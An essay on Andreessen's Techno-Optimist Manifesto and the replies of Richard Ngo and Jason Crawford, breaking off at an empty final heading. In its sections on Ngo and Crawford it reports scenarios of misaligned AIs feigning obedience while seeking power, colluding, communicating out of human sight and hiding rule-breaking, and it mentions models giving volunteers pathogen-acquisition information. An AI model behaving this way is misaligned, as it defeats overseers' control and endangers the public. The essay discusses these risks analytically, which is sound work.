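# Techno-humanism after the Techno-Optimist Manifesto: Richard Ngo's essay and Jason Crawford's philosophy of progress

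## The Techno-Optimist Manifesto and the two writers who answered its outlook

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay of about 5,000 words that the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), on 16 October 2023. It defends techno-optimism, the view that technology and free markets reliably make human life better and that people should advance them as fast as possible. Andreessen also names ideas he considers enemies, including existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. By then, this risk worried many of the people building artificial intelligence.

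Two writers who admire technology took issue with this outlook before the end of November. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied to the manifesto by name in his essay "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century". Jason Crawford, founder of the organisation The Roots of Progress, wrote against an online movement close to Andreessen. Both have separately used the word "techno-humanism" for a pro-technology outlook whose goal is human values or well-being, though they mean slightly different things by it.

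### What Andreessen wrote

The manifesto opens with "We are being lied to". Andreessen says the lie is that technology takes jobs, ruins the environment and threatens the future. He begins his reply by arguing that everything good comes from economic growth, and that a society that stops growing turns to internal fighting and eventually dies. He counts only three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because developed countries are losing population and natural resources are limited, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source.

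Andreessen then goes further, claiming that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology created it. As evidence, he lists past successes, such as the Green Revolution (the spread of high-yield crops in the mid-20th century) against starvation, and vaccines against pandemics. These successes are a fair reason for confidence in technology as a whole, but they don't show that it can solve every material problem, because he listed only problems that people had already solved.

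In Andreessen's account, markets direct the economy. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, where no central planner can collect it, but that prices summarise it for everyone. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of its economic value and the rest goes to society. He therefore calls innovation in a market "inherently philanthropic". He does not oppose welfare programmes in general, since he thinks market wealth pays for them, but he rejects a universal basic income, saying it would turn people into "zoo animals".

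Andreessen calls technology and markets together the techno-capital machine, a term he credits to Nick Land, the British philosopher most associated with accelerationism. He calls himself an accelerationist too, and defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". In the loop he describes, technological advances speed up further advances, prices fall, people spend what they save on new things, and entrepreneurs invent more to meet the demand. He wants to feed the loop with intelligence and energy until physical goods become as cheap as pencils, and he thinks the world population could easily reach 50 billion. He also insists that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. Land's own view of where the machine leads is much darker for humans, which Ngo emphasized.

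Andreessen describes AI as a "universal problem solver", expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, and concludes that any slowing of its development will cause deaths. The essay's strongest claim is that a death is "a form of murder" if AI would have prevented it and somebody stopped that AI from existing. 404 Media, a technology news site, paraphrased this slightly more broadly, as the view that impeding AI in any way is murder.

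On either wording, the argument depends on treating a failure to save someone as equivalent to killing them. Most moral codes and legal systems don't do this, and Andreessen gives no reason to. He also leaves out the deaths that AI might cause. If developers built a system in haste and it killed people whom slower work would have spared, the same reasoning would count those deaths against the haste. People who study existential risk disagree about whether that could happen and on what scale, so the murder claim is persuasive only to a reader who has already settled that question in Andreessen's favour.

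He does not engage with those people's reasons. He writes that his enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades. He lists a dozen names for it, with "existential risk" first. Some, such as "de-growth", stand for positions that a techno-optimist could hardly accept. Others refer to ordinary work. Every bank and airline does "risk management", and "trust and safety" is the usual name for the teams that deal with abuse on websites.

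Andreessen then gives a longer list of enemies, which includes stagnation, socialism and bureaucracy but also monopolies and regulatory capture (when companies come to control the agencies that regulate them). He is especially angry about the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that people should hold a technology back while its dangers remain uncertain. He calls it deeply immoral and blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale. He thinks the people who hold these ideas suffer from resentment and need help to find their way out, but he doesn't answer their arguments. The manifesto doesn't name effective altruism or AI safety research, though "existential risk" covers much of what AI safety researchers worry about.

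The day after publication, Fortune (2023) called the manifesto a "political-economic tract" in defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Andreessen had tried to prevent that reading by writing that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Fortune's description seems fairer, since the manifesto lists statism, collectivism and central planning among its enemies.

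The label was in dispute within the week. In a commentary three days later, Fortune (2023) quoted Gary Marcus, a founder of two AI companies, as saying, "I am a techno-optimist, too". Marcus added that long-term optimism about technology doesn't require ignoring its risks. The commentary also contrasted Andreessen's tone with that of Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team. Ng had told an audience that week that AI was the solution and not the problem, but he at least acknowledged the fears about it. Andreessen took listeners' questions about the essay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a recorded conversation with his business partner. His firm posted the conversation again on 1 January 2026, so it has evidently not disowned the essay.

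### Accelerationists, effective altruists and the progress movement

Andreessen ends with a list of "patron saints" in place of notes and citations, and tells readers to read their work. The list has 56 entries, according to an encyclopedia article on the essay, *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Most are economists, inventors or writers, and one, John Galt, is a character in a novel by Ayn Rand. The first two are the Twitter accounts @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, then the best-known voices of effective accelerationism.

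Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants people to develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. It formed on Twitter in 2022, and its name is a play on effective altruism. Andreessen never uses the full name in the manifesto, but he embraces accelerationism and honours two of the movement's leading accounts, so readers had good reason to read the essay as a manifesto for e/acc too.

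Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and calculation. Much of its early work was finding the charities that save the most lives per dollar in poor countries. Part of the movement works on preventing human extinction from engineered pandemics or misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with what people want from it).

The progress movement, also called progress studies, is a loose community that studies and promotes scientific, technological and economic progress. The economist Tyler Cowen and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison coined the name "progress studies" in a 2019 magazine article. Members of the movement tend to write about particular obstacles, such as why permits for housing and power lines take so long, or why a vaccine that works can spend years waiting for approval.

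By late 2023 accelerationists and effective altruists were openly at odds, and effective altruism (EA) had suffered setbacks. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed a year earlier. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, said he acted on EA principles and had begun to fund major EA projects. In early November 2023 a jury convicted him of fraud. Two weeks later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned to the job within days.

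In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future* (2023), Crawford attributed the OpenAI fight to AI safety concerns that effective altruists had long promoted, and the popularity of e/acc to a backlash against EA and its sense of doom. After readers objected to his account of OpenAI, he granted that it was quite possibly wrong and that outsiders did not really know. The mood he described was real enough, whatever the board's motives.

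The progress movement had something in common with each camp. It shared the accelerationists' enthusiasm for growth and invention, and some of its members were interested in catastrophic risk. Crawford's newsletter for that week reflected both interests. Along with his essay, he sent out a digest of links dated 24 November, with items on rocket launches and small nuclear reactors. The digest also linked to an experiment in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt had volunteers pose as bioterrorists and ask two language models how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. One of the models gave some volunteers most of the information they needed.

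Outsiders have sometimes treated this whole range of views as one ideology. The philosopher Émile Torres groups a set of beliefs about the future under the acronym TESCREAL, including effective altruism and transhumanism, the project of using technology to carry people beyond their biological limits. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that an effective altruist may well accept the arguments for worrying about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism. Similarly, Andreessen, Ngo and Crawford all thought in 2023 that technology and markets had done enormous good, but nobody could have predicted what each of them thought about AI from that alone.

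### Who Ngo and Crawford are, and who wrote what

Ngo came to the subject from AI safety. In October 2023 he was a researcher at OpenAI, which he left a year later. He had previously worked at the AI company DeepMind and had put together a widely used introductory course on the risks of advanced AI. He also writes *Mind the Future*, a blog on the future. The newsletter directory Reletter lists him as the blog's only author and describes him as "Futurist and writer".

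In later comments on the effective altruism forum, Ngo says he joined the movement over a decade ago and counts himself among the longtime members who have now disengaged. He adds that he has become sceptical of both its AI safety side and its "original spirit". It would be a mistake to read these later views into what he wrote in 2023.

Crawford started from the history of technology. A former software engineer and start-up founder, he has written about progress since 2017, at first on a blog called The Roots of Progress. The blog grew into a nonprofit, now the Roots of Progress Institute, which launched a fellowship for writers on the subject in 2023. Crawford saw the danger from AI as one of several hard questions that anyone who argues for progress has to answer, while Ngo saw it as the main reason to give up techno-optimism in its simple form.

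Ngo and Crawford have both advocated techno-humanism, but Ngo alone wrote "Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century." He wrote the essay in October 2023 as a direct response to Andreessen. He agrees with much of the manifesto but argues that the power of technology itself, especially AI, has made the manifesto's philosophy outdated.

Crawford published "Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future" in late November 2023. Its central claim is that safety is part of progress. Neither the word "techno-humanism" nor Andreessen's name appears in it. When readers took the essay for an attack on effective altruism, Crawford added the note "This is really about e/acc". He adopted "techno-humanism" as the name of his own philosophy only in July 2024, when he began publishing his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto* in instalments. In *Chapter 3, Ode to Man*, he presents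 techno-humanism as "a type of humanism".

Crawford noted Andreessen's manifesto when it appeared but did not answer it. He listed it in an earlier digest of links that autumn, with eight reactions from other writers. Two came from people Andreessen had just named as patron saints. Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, found the manifesto "clarifying and self-consistent" but "incomplete", and the journalist Virginia Postrel compared it to a Rorschach test.

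Crawford said he had not written a response yet. He sent readers to his earlier pieces on solutionism, his word for the attitude that problems and risks are real and that people can solve them. He offered it as a third way between complacent optimism and defeatist pessimism. He didn't say whether he thought Andreessen complacent. In his November essay, he directed a complaint about "blind, complacent optimism" at e/acc, though a reader with the manifesto fresh in mind could easily have applied it to Andreessen.

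## Richard Ngo's case for techno-humanism, October 2023

Ngo begins his reply to Andreessen with the early economists, who studied economies without limited liability companies, trade unions or modern labour markets. Their theories were often right for their own time but wrong, sometimes disastrously, for later ones. He thinks the same is true of techno-optimism, so he agrees with Andreessen about most of the past but rejects his philosophy for this century.

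### What Ngo grants, and three cracks

Ngo grants that techno-optimism was "fundamentally correct" as a guide to improving the world for almost all of human history, and that people still underrate what technology could do about extreme poverty, climate change and tropical disease. His main example of obstructed technology is RTS,S, a malaria vaccine that spent 23 years in clinical trials. He blames six of those years on "precautions" by the World Health Organization, which held out after other regulators had approved the vaccine.

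He is equally enthusiastic about individual liberty. He argues that even an ideally benevolent government couldn't compete with billions of people using the tools they have to improve their own lives, and that someone always eventually captures or subverts centralised power. This distrust of centralised power stops him from drawing a conclusion that his later argument about AI seems to suggest.

Ngo then describes three "cracks" in techno-optimism, which are harms that have grown along with technology. The first is the scale of war. Machine guns and rapid-firing artillery made the First World War a slaughter, the Second ended with nuclear weapons, and the Cold War put all of civilisation at risk. Ngo doesn't think deterrence was enough to prevent a nuclear war. He credits luck and a few individuals, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a missile warning to be false.

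Ngo concludes that people will need much stronger mechanisms to keep anyone from deploying the next weapon of that power. One reader asked whether he meant that nobody should build such a weapon or that nobody should use it. Ngo doesn't settle this in the essay. The distinction matters a good deal for AI because a company that has built a very capable AI has a strong incentive to use it immediately, whereas a warhead can sit in a silo for decades.

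The second crack is exploitation, since technology lets the powerful oppress far more victims at once. Ngo mentions the Atlantic slave trade and the mass killings under communist and fascist regimes, but he spends longer on factory farming because nobody can dismiss it as a mistake of the past. Factory farming started less than a century ago, with advances in logistics and disease control. He says it now kills about as many animals each year as the number of humans who have ever lived.

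The third is vulnerability to reckless or malicious use of technology. He cites gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that can make it more dangerous. He says that scientists with Chinese and American funding probably engineered the COVID pandemic. People still dispute that, but his argument depends only on whether such research could start a pandemic.

Ngo then replies on the techno-optimists' behalf that wars can be bigger in a richer world but are also much rarer, that cheap and tasty meat substitutes will end factory farming, and that people may "stumble through" with their most dangerous weapons, as they have so far. If war, factory farming and dangerous weapons were the main problem, Ngo says, he would still be a techno-optimist, though with misgivings, because any remedy that undermined techno-optimism would be worse than the problems themselves.

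The reply about weapons is weaker than Ngo allows, since he has just said that luck prevented nuclear war, and past luck is poor evidence about the next weapon. Still, his concession makes the rest of the essay easier to assess. Readers who think he exaggerates the danger from bombs and viruses can set the cracks aside, but they still have to address what he says about AI.

### AI as a tool, then as an agent

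Ngo gives up techno-optimism because he expects humans to stop being the most intelligent beings on earth. According to the podcast Manifold, he was on an OpenAI governance team that worked on predicting the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

Ngo expects the change to come in two stages. In the first, people use AI systems as tools. Individuals can do and invent far more, which increases the benefits of freedom but also the dangers of war, exploitation and careless or malicious use. Ngo says neither he nor anyone else knows which effect will be larger, because predicting whether a technology will favour attackers or defenders would require foreseeing all the uses inventors will find for it. He calls rushing ahead and sorting out the problems afterwards a fragile strategy, because even if one country uses the technology responsibly, many others will not.

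In the second stage, AI systems become agents with values of their own. Ngo argues that as people hand over longer and more complicated tasks, the AIs have to make more choices about which outcomes to favour, and eventually it makes no sense to call them tools. Techno-optimists trust freedom because free people tend to push the world towards what people value, but if AIs make many of the decisions, they will push it towards their own values instead. He adds that this might happen only once AIs are much more intelligent than humans, but he wants people to plan for it well in advance.

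Ngo thinks a good outcome is the most likely. Humans are short-sighted, often selfish and sometimes sadistic, so AIs might look after human values better than humans do. If developers train them to be wise and kind, AIs could act as teachers and mentors who help people improve without overriding their judgement.

The bad outcome begins with misaligned AIs, whose values conflict with human ones. They would appear to follow instructions while consistently making choices that increased their own power and reduced that of humans. At first this wouldn't matter much, because people could shut down any system they caught misbehaving. But Ngo expects AIs to coordinate with each other much better than humans can, to communicate in ways humans can't interpret, and to do work humans can't check. Hundreds of millions of people would also be using copies of a single model every day, so a small bias in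 its decisions would have large effects.

Economists call the underlying difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more and may want something different. Ngo says the danger with superhuman agents is less financial loss than something like political instability, in which careless principals lose control altogether.

He gives no probability for this and sends readers who want the evidence to an open letter, a position paper and a course. In the essay itself he relies on two premises. One is that nobody understands how an AI's motivations develop or how they carry over to new situations. The other is that people should be wary of letting AIs much more capable than themselves accumulate power unless they have very good reasons to trust them. I would accept both—

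so a cautious techno-optimist might answer—and still ask why an AI should want power in the first place. Ngo has little to offer that reader here. His premises justify caution, but they don't show that the bad outcome is likely.

The comparison with human principals and agents also gives some reason for hope. Shareholders hire auditors and rival managers to keep control of managers who know more than they do. Using some AIs to check others could work in the same way, unless the AIs tended to join in each other's misbehaviour.

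Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post of one researcher's intuitions, bears on several of these forecasts. It describes continuing exponential growth in what AI can do, most visibly in a graph from the evaluator METR, which tracks the length of task that AI models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. In early 2025 that length was about an hour. The growth fits Ngo's expectation of longer and more complex delegated work. He also expected AI to speed up AI research, and Windows on Theory describes a possible recent upward bend in the curve as developers start using AI to build AI. The post also gives some support to his hopes, since it describes more capable models as better aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes.

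### A term borrowed from Yuval Harari

Ngo wants a philosophy that respects the record of technology and liberty but makes sure they promote human values. He says many effective altruists already think this way but are united by beliefs about their obligations, whereas he wants a shared vision of the future. Transhumanists have such a vision, but he finds it so individualist that it overlooks the relationships and communities that give most people's lives meaning. So he takes the word "techno-humanism" from the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

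Harari used the term "techno-humanism" in his book *Homo Deus*, published in English in 2016, for one of two new religions that he expected to come out of Silicon Valley. He told WIRED (2017) that techno-humanists want to make humans more powerful by creating cyborgs and connecting people to computers, but still treat human interests and desires as the highest authority. Believers in the rival religion, Dataism, think that humans have completed their task and should hand over to new kinds of entities, according to a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *On Homo Deus*, his review on the blog Overcoming Bias.

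In *Week Three*, the writer Calum Chace explains why Harari thought techno-humanism incoherent. Techno-humanists treat the human will as the source of all authority, but once people can redesign their will, they can make themselves want anything, so their will can no longer settle what they ought to do.

Spiekermann (2022), in *Why Harari might not be the best political advisor you can pick*, concluded from 286 coded passages of the book that Harari "fully buys into" the transhumanist story. But her coders found his tone mostly neutral, and a neutral description of an ideology is weak evidence that the writer believes it. The explicit objection that Chace quotes seems to be better evidence of what Harari thought of techno-humanism.

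Ngo broadly accepts Harari's description, but he thinks the re-engineering of human brains is a long way off. For the nearer future he proposes a different "upgrade", a deep scientific understanding of human values and of how technology can serve them. "We understand machines but not minds; algorithms but not institutions", he writes. He blames this lack of understanding for bad political decisions, misaligned AI and a more fragile society. He admits that critics of technology often say something similar, but he would rather use science and technology than defer to academic humanities departments, as he complains those critics usually want to do. He thinks these departments produce more ideology than understanding.

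Ngo proposes that researchers study artificial minds and their motivations, both to build more trustworthy AIs and to learn about human minds. People would run experiments online with prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, and with adversarial collaborations, where opponents in a dispute design a study together. Political reformers would start with better voting systems and draw on game theory and bargaining theory to go further. Scientists would also need ways to verify the knowledge AIs produce, to avoid repeating the replication failures that trouble many fields today. As grounds for hope, Ngo points out that economists and evolutionary biologists made sense of very complex subjects with a few core insights, and that Wikipedia succeeded beyond all expectations.

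Harari's objection also applies to this version, though less directly, because nobody in Ngo's near future rewires a brain. In his favoured outcome, AI mentors help people become better. If the mentors change what people want, people's satisfaction can't show that the mentors did well. Ngo could answer that human teachers raise the same problem and that societies cope with it. But human teachers are numerous and disagree with each other, whereas he expects hundreds of millions of people to share one model.

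Better voting systems could take decades to spread, while Ngo expects AI to advance fast, so techno-humanism has to rely mostly on the study of AI motivations in the short run. His later writing makes that study look harder. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people want, played a major part in making AI more powerful.

One of his examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers with safety motives developed it for language models, and it went into ChatGPT, whose launch he calls one of the most accelerating events in the history of AI. He concludes that no widely used definition of "alignment research" now picks out work that is robustly good for the world. He still values understanding, and is enthusiastic about using a theory of intelligence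 to align AIs that other people build without one. On his later view, the 2023 remedy therefore needs a way to distinguish research that improves understanding from research that mostly produces stronger models.

### Lives lost to delay and fractions of the future

Ngo's case against haste starts with Nick Land, the accelerationist philosopher whom Andreessen cites. Land expects humans to lose control and welcomes it: "Nothing human makes it out of the near future". Ngo shudders at this, and thinks Land's extreme position reflects a problem at the core of techno-optimism, which is that the faster people go, the less time they have to notice that they are drifting away from what they care about. One reader suspected that Andreessen had borrowed Land's economics but not his desire for a future without humans. That is probably right, since Andreessen insists that technology works for people,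 but Ngo's point about speed doesn't depend on what Andreessen wants.

Ngo acknowledges that slowing down does harm. Techno-optimists measure that harm in millions of lives, an "invisible graveyard" that politicians and bureaucrats ignore. Techno-humanists, in his sense of the term, measure the harm from recklessness as an expected fraction of humanity's entire future, which is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the fraction of the future it would destroy.

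The futurist David Wood writes on dw2blog that he often hears people accept the risk from AI because, without major progress in AI, ageing is certain to kill them. Suppose advanced AI would end all death on the day it arrived. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, so about 0.75% of everyone alive would die during a year's delay. If the delay lowered the chance of AI killing everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would be expected to save more lives than were lost during it, even without counting anyone yet to be born. Whether it would lower the risk that much depends on how people used the year, and Ngo offers no estimate.

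Counting future generations makes the comparison far more lopsided. If humanity could one day settle other galaxies, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs almost any number of present deaths. Ngo accepts this arithmetic but distrusts it, because people have used the same kind of calculation to justify centralised power, totalitarianism and atrocities. He wants everyone to be "extremely, extremely careful" before they let humanity's whole future override time-tested principles.

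He doesn't rule it out, however, and he gives no test for when the stakes are high enough. This is the largest gap in the essay, because strong brakes on AI might well require a very powerful government or international body. Ngo (2024) returned to the worry the following summer in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that significantly increase its own power. He said much the same of big companies, and AI companies in particular.

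In the 2023 essay, Ngo favors cooperation. He writes that humanity used to be like a toddler who kept falling over without much danger, and is now like a teenager who drives fast and could wreck itself. The car is already accelerating, so the steering wheel and brakes are what need work. He wants these to be more targeted than today's regulations, which he calls "blunt cudgels". He thinks both camps want the same outcome and disagree about the order of the steps.

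He then challenges each side. He wants techno-optimists to be more ambitious and work on the things that have been hardest to improve, such as political decision-making, in case the danger comes from too much technology and not too little. He also wants them to have more faith in growth, which has been exponential for millennia and which AI will probably speed up, even if overregulation and campaigns against building look alarming in any one news cycle. He says someone who believes this can favour slower AI progress in the way a driver brakes before a sharp bend.

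Techno-humanists need a positive vision that people would fight for, and Ngo admits that he has only sketched one. They should also take the record of techno-optimism more seriously. People have consistently underrated new technology, partly because working out which breakthroughs are possible is much of the work of making them. They have also underrated liberty, whose value lies largely in discoveries that no planner could have predicted. This point counts somewhat against Ngo's own programme, because if planners can't foresee which technologies will matter, they will also struggle to put them in a safe order.

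### Readers' objections

One reader agreed that human values should guide progress but was puzzled by the new name, since techno-optimists already seemed to be humanists. The reader cited Crawford, whose Roots of Progress regularly shared projects such as a start-up that makes beautiful sculpture cheaper and a venture to eradicate tooth decay with bacteria, and asked why the humanist side of techno-optimism should be split off rather than strengthened. Others also saw techno-optimism as humanist. The economics writer Noah Smith titled a section of Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism* "Techno-optimism is humanism", although he thinks that technology doesn't always make life better and that good policy matters a great deal.

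This is a fair complaint about the label, and Crawford later used the word for his own philosophy. But it doesn't refute Ngo's argument. Ngo accuses techno-optimists of assuming that technology and freedom will keep serving human goals once AIs make many of the decisions, not of having inhuman goals. A company that makes lovely sculpture affordable isn't evidence for or against that assumption.

Another reader accepted most of Ngo's specific points but found the essay alienating, because he seemed to equate techno-optimism with technological progress. The belief that technology is often good, and better than people think, can change with evidence. Techno-optimism as an identity adds an emotional attachment to that belief, which this reader thought pulls people away from the truth, citing Andreessen as the example.

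Ngo only partly answers this objection. He changes his mind about a philosophy he plainly loves, and he asks both camps to criticise each other. But he also wants techno-humanists to have a vision that inspires people to fight for it. People who fight for a vision become attached to it, so the objection applies to his philosophy as much as to Andreessen's.

A third reader asked whether humanism itself contributes to the suffering of farmed animals by putting human minds above all others. The same comment blamed "something very like humanism" for the slave trade and the Holocaust, which is hard to sustain because the people responsible denied the humanity of their victims. The question about animals is better. Ngo cares about them. He counts factory farming as one of his three cracks, and he regrets that farmed animals, wild animals and artificial minds remain outside most people's concern.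 Yet he defines the goal of techno-humanism as promoting "our values", and most people's values have so far allowed them to eat factory-farmed meat. He seems to expect that people would want to stop if they understood their values better. He may be right, but he gives no argument for it, and his definition would not protect the animals if he were wrong.

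## Crawford's case that safety is part of progress, 2023

Ngo worried about the goals AI systems might develop. Crawford came to AI safety from the history of boilers, X-ray machines and cars, and he saw AI as the latest of many inventions that people have had to make safe. By November 2023, when he wrote about effective accelerationism, he had been using the word "solutionism" for two years and had published several essays on safety.

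### Earlier essays on safety and AI

In "Towards a philosophy of safety", an essay he sent subscribers in September 2022, Crawford argued that safety is one of the dimensions along which technology improves, like speed or cost. Inventors developed railway air brakes and sprinkler systems mainly to save lives. Drug trials cost money and delay new medicines, but Crawford counts better trials as pharmaceutical progress in their own right.

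He acknowledged in that essay that engineers sometimes have to give up speed for safety, but only once they have as much of both as current technology allows. A new invention can improve performance and safety together. The electric bulb, for example, gave better light than an oil lamp and reduced the risk of fire. He thought societies can be too cautious about some risks while neglecting others, with too much airport screening and perhaps too little effort to stop pathogens escaping from laboratories.

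Crawford rejected a general slowdown and wanted any ban on research to be narrow or temporary. His model was the Asilomar conference of 1975, when geneticists voluntarily stopped certain experiments for about eight months while they worked out safety procedures. He also liked differential technological development, which means steering research so that protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. For example, researchers might develop faster ways to make vaccines before they develop more powerful tools for genetic engineering. He warned that judging which technologies are protective and which are dangerous takes deep expertise, and that controlling the order in which they arrive might take worldwide coordination.

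Crawford turned to AI in March 2023 with *Four lenses on AI risks*, a Roots of Progress essay that compares AI with more familiar things. AI is software, so it will have bugs, and some will appear only after release. It is also a complex system like a financial market, which can look stable and then collapse with little warning. As AI systems start to act on people's behalf, they may behave like dishonest employees who pursue their own aims or learn to hide their rule-breaking. A very advanced AI might resemble a stronger civilisation or a more intelligent species, which could keep humans as pets or wipe them out through neglect.

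For an AI that resembles a dishonest employee, Crawford's minimum rule is that people shouldn't give it more power than they would give a human, or watch it less closely. Humans already restrain each other with laws, reputation and limits on power. Those restraints work largely because no one person is much stronger than everybody else, so they offer little help against an AI that resembles a superior species. Crawford said he had no solutions yet for any of these problems, and that how much a reader worries about extinction probably depends on whether the species comparison seems far-fetched or obvious.

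Later that year he addressed *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, published on The Roots of Progress, to people who love technology and get angry at talk of AI doom. He thought they had some reason to be angry, because excessive concern for safety has stunted nuclear power and delayed medicines, and sincere worriers often end up allied with companies that only want to keep out competitors. In 1820s Britain, before any passenger locomotive service existed, one critic hoped that Parliament would limit trains to eight or nine miles an hour.

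Crawford asked these readers to imagine what they would think about AI if there were no political fight over it. They didn't have to believe in misaligned AI to see a danger, he said, because simple bugs could cause disasters once AI controlled planes, power plants and financial markets. For a long time people had made technology safe by waiting for accidents and then fixing the causes. This worked, but only after people had been killed or maimed. Many X-ray technicians, for example, needed amputations because nobody had shielded the machines. Crawford approved of the 20th-century shift towards testing products before sale, and he wanted AI developers to carry it further.

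This history is less reassuring about extinction than about ordinary accidents. Engineers could learn from boiler explosions because enough of them survived to study what went wrong. People would have to foresee the danger from an AI that could kill everyone, and Crawford had written in 2022 that such foresight has limits, beyond which it becomes prophecy. Nobody guessed at first that X-rays, a much simpler technology than AI, were harmful.

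Crawford also argued that if technologists offered no plan that let AI development continue, a worried public would adopt someone else's plan. He feared a new agency that would demand proof of safety for every AI system and approve nothing for decades, as he thought had happened with nuclear power. He preferred the American approach to self-driving cars, which companies were introducing in small, cautious steps.

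In July 2023 he was a guest on the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had called that spring for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The conversation covered insurance, subsidies and bug bounties (payments to people who find flaws) as ways to reduce AI risk, and whether to slow down specific technologies.

### The November essay

Crawford published "Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future" on The Roots of Progress within about two weeks of OpenAI's board dismissing Altman on 17 November 2023. He opens with the fall of effective altruism. The pandemic had made its members look prescient, and a successful book had put them on the cover of *Time*, but the collapse of FTX and the crisis at OpenAI followed. His examples are Bankman-Fried, who made double-or-nothing bets until FTX collapsed, and Helen Toner, a member of OpenAI's board.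 He thought Toner had been prepared to see OpenAI ruined over a vague sense that it was moving too fast or becoming too commercial. It seemed to him that effective altruism, a philosophy meant to prevent catastrophes, was causing some.

His other complaint about effective altruism is its mood. He accepts that effective altruists hope for an abundant future, but says they mostly think about what might go wrong, including human extinction. "Frankly, it's exhausting", he writes. That may well explain why people were leaving for a more cheerful movement, but it doesn't tell us whether the danger is real.

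Crawford then turns to e/acc, which he calls a meme and not a philosophy because he finds little in it beyond "memes and vibes". He loves the vibe for its boldness, its admiration for inventors and builders, and its promise of the future he wants. But he argues that a mood is not enough to answer hard questions about risk, safety and governance.

Crawford was probably too quick to say that e/acc had no ideas. One commenter on his essay divided the movement into people who want AI to cure diseases sooner and people who think AI will replace humans and welcome that. The second view is a philosophical position, and is much more alarming than thoughtless enthusiasm. Ngo had addressed it a month earlier when he discussed Nick Land. Crawford doesn't address it, so his essay works best against accelerationists who already want humans to flourish.

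Crawford gives those accelerationists a practical reason to take risk seriously, which is that mainstream culture is so fearful of technology that "the world will never accept a cavalier approach". This would be a poor reason by itself, because a company can calm the public with measures that look impressive but protect nobody. Crawford had complained about such safety theatre in 2022. His more important reason is that not dying is one of the best features of the future he argues for, in which people would also be free from random catastrophes, natural or human-caused. He therefore concludes that safety is "a part of progress, not something opposed to it".

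Crawford describes safety as something people achieve through "engineering excellence and sound governance". On this view, a dangerous technology won't become safe on its own, and avoiding it won't make the world safe either, since people were dying from natural causes long before industry added its own dangers. He ends by naming people he considers serious defenders of progress, such as Eli Dourado in policy and Casey Handmer in energy, and asks everyone who values progress to make the most honest case for it they can, including the counterarguments.

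### When safety costs speed

Crawford's claim is a good answer to anyone who sees safety as opposed to progress. If people want technology because it makes their lives longer and better, then a technology that kills them has failed by their own standard. An accelerationist who dismisses those deaths has to explain why faster progress is worth wanting.

But people who share a goal can still disagree about what to give up for it. By Crawford's reasoning, the malaria vaccine in Ngo's essay and the long trials that checked its safety were both progress. That doesn't settle whether the last few years of trials were worth the lives lost to malaria in the meantime.

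A commenter on the Progress Forum, where The Roots of Progress also posted the essay, raised much the same trade-off as Ngo, between the cures AI might bring and the chance of extinction. Two people could accept Crawford's whole case that safety is part of progress and still disagree about how fast to go. One who counts all future people and thinks AI very dangerous might accept a delay of 1,000 years for a little more safety, while one who cares mostly about people alive today and thinks the risk small would go much faster.

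Crawford's 2023 essay is less explicit about trade-offs than his 2022 essay, which discussed them at length. In a chapter of his later book, published by Freethink as *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he says that solutionism doesn't mean slowing progress or trading safety against it. That is true if "progress" already includes safety, but then we still have to choose between faster progress and safer progress, which is no easier.

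It is also uncertain how much engineering can do to make AI safe. In The Roots of Progress' *2023 in review* (2023), Crawford praised the "very sensible" writing of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, on AI risk. In one of the pieces Crawford recommended, Steinhardt argues that deep neural networks are hard to control in ways that standard engineering ideas, such as redundancy and modularity, don't address. If he is right, the methods that made bridges and aircraft safe won't be enough for AI, and until developers have new ones, safety will have to depend more on governance.

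Crawford is least specific, however, about the governance he wants. In an essay from earlier in 2023, listed in the same review, he argued that regulators should move beyond reviewing and approving products. But in the November essay he doesn't say who should decide when a company is moving too fast. OpenAI had given that power to a nonprofit board, and when the board dismissed the chief executive, Crawford treated the result as a catastrophe. He may have been right about that decision, but he doesn't say what a sound board would have done differently or who should have had the final word.

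Another commenter on the forum pointed out that closing a company is sometimes right, for example if it puts lead in children's toys or builds nuclear plants that are about to melt down. Crawford told a critic elsewhere that Toner, unlike Bankman-Fried, seemed to have acted honestly, but that destroying OpenAI would have wasted an enormous amount of value and was far from justified. His view depends on OpenAI's products being worth much more than the danger they created, which effective altruists and accelerationists were arguing about.

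### Comments, corrections and Vitalik Buterin's essay

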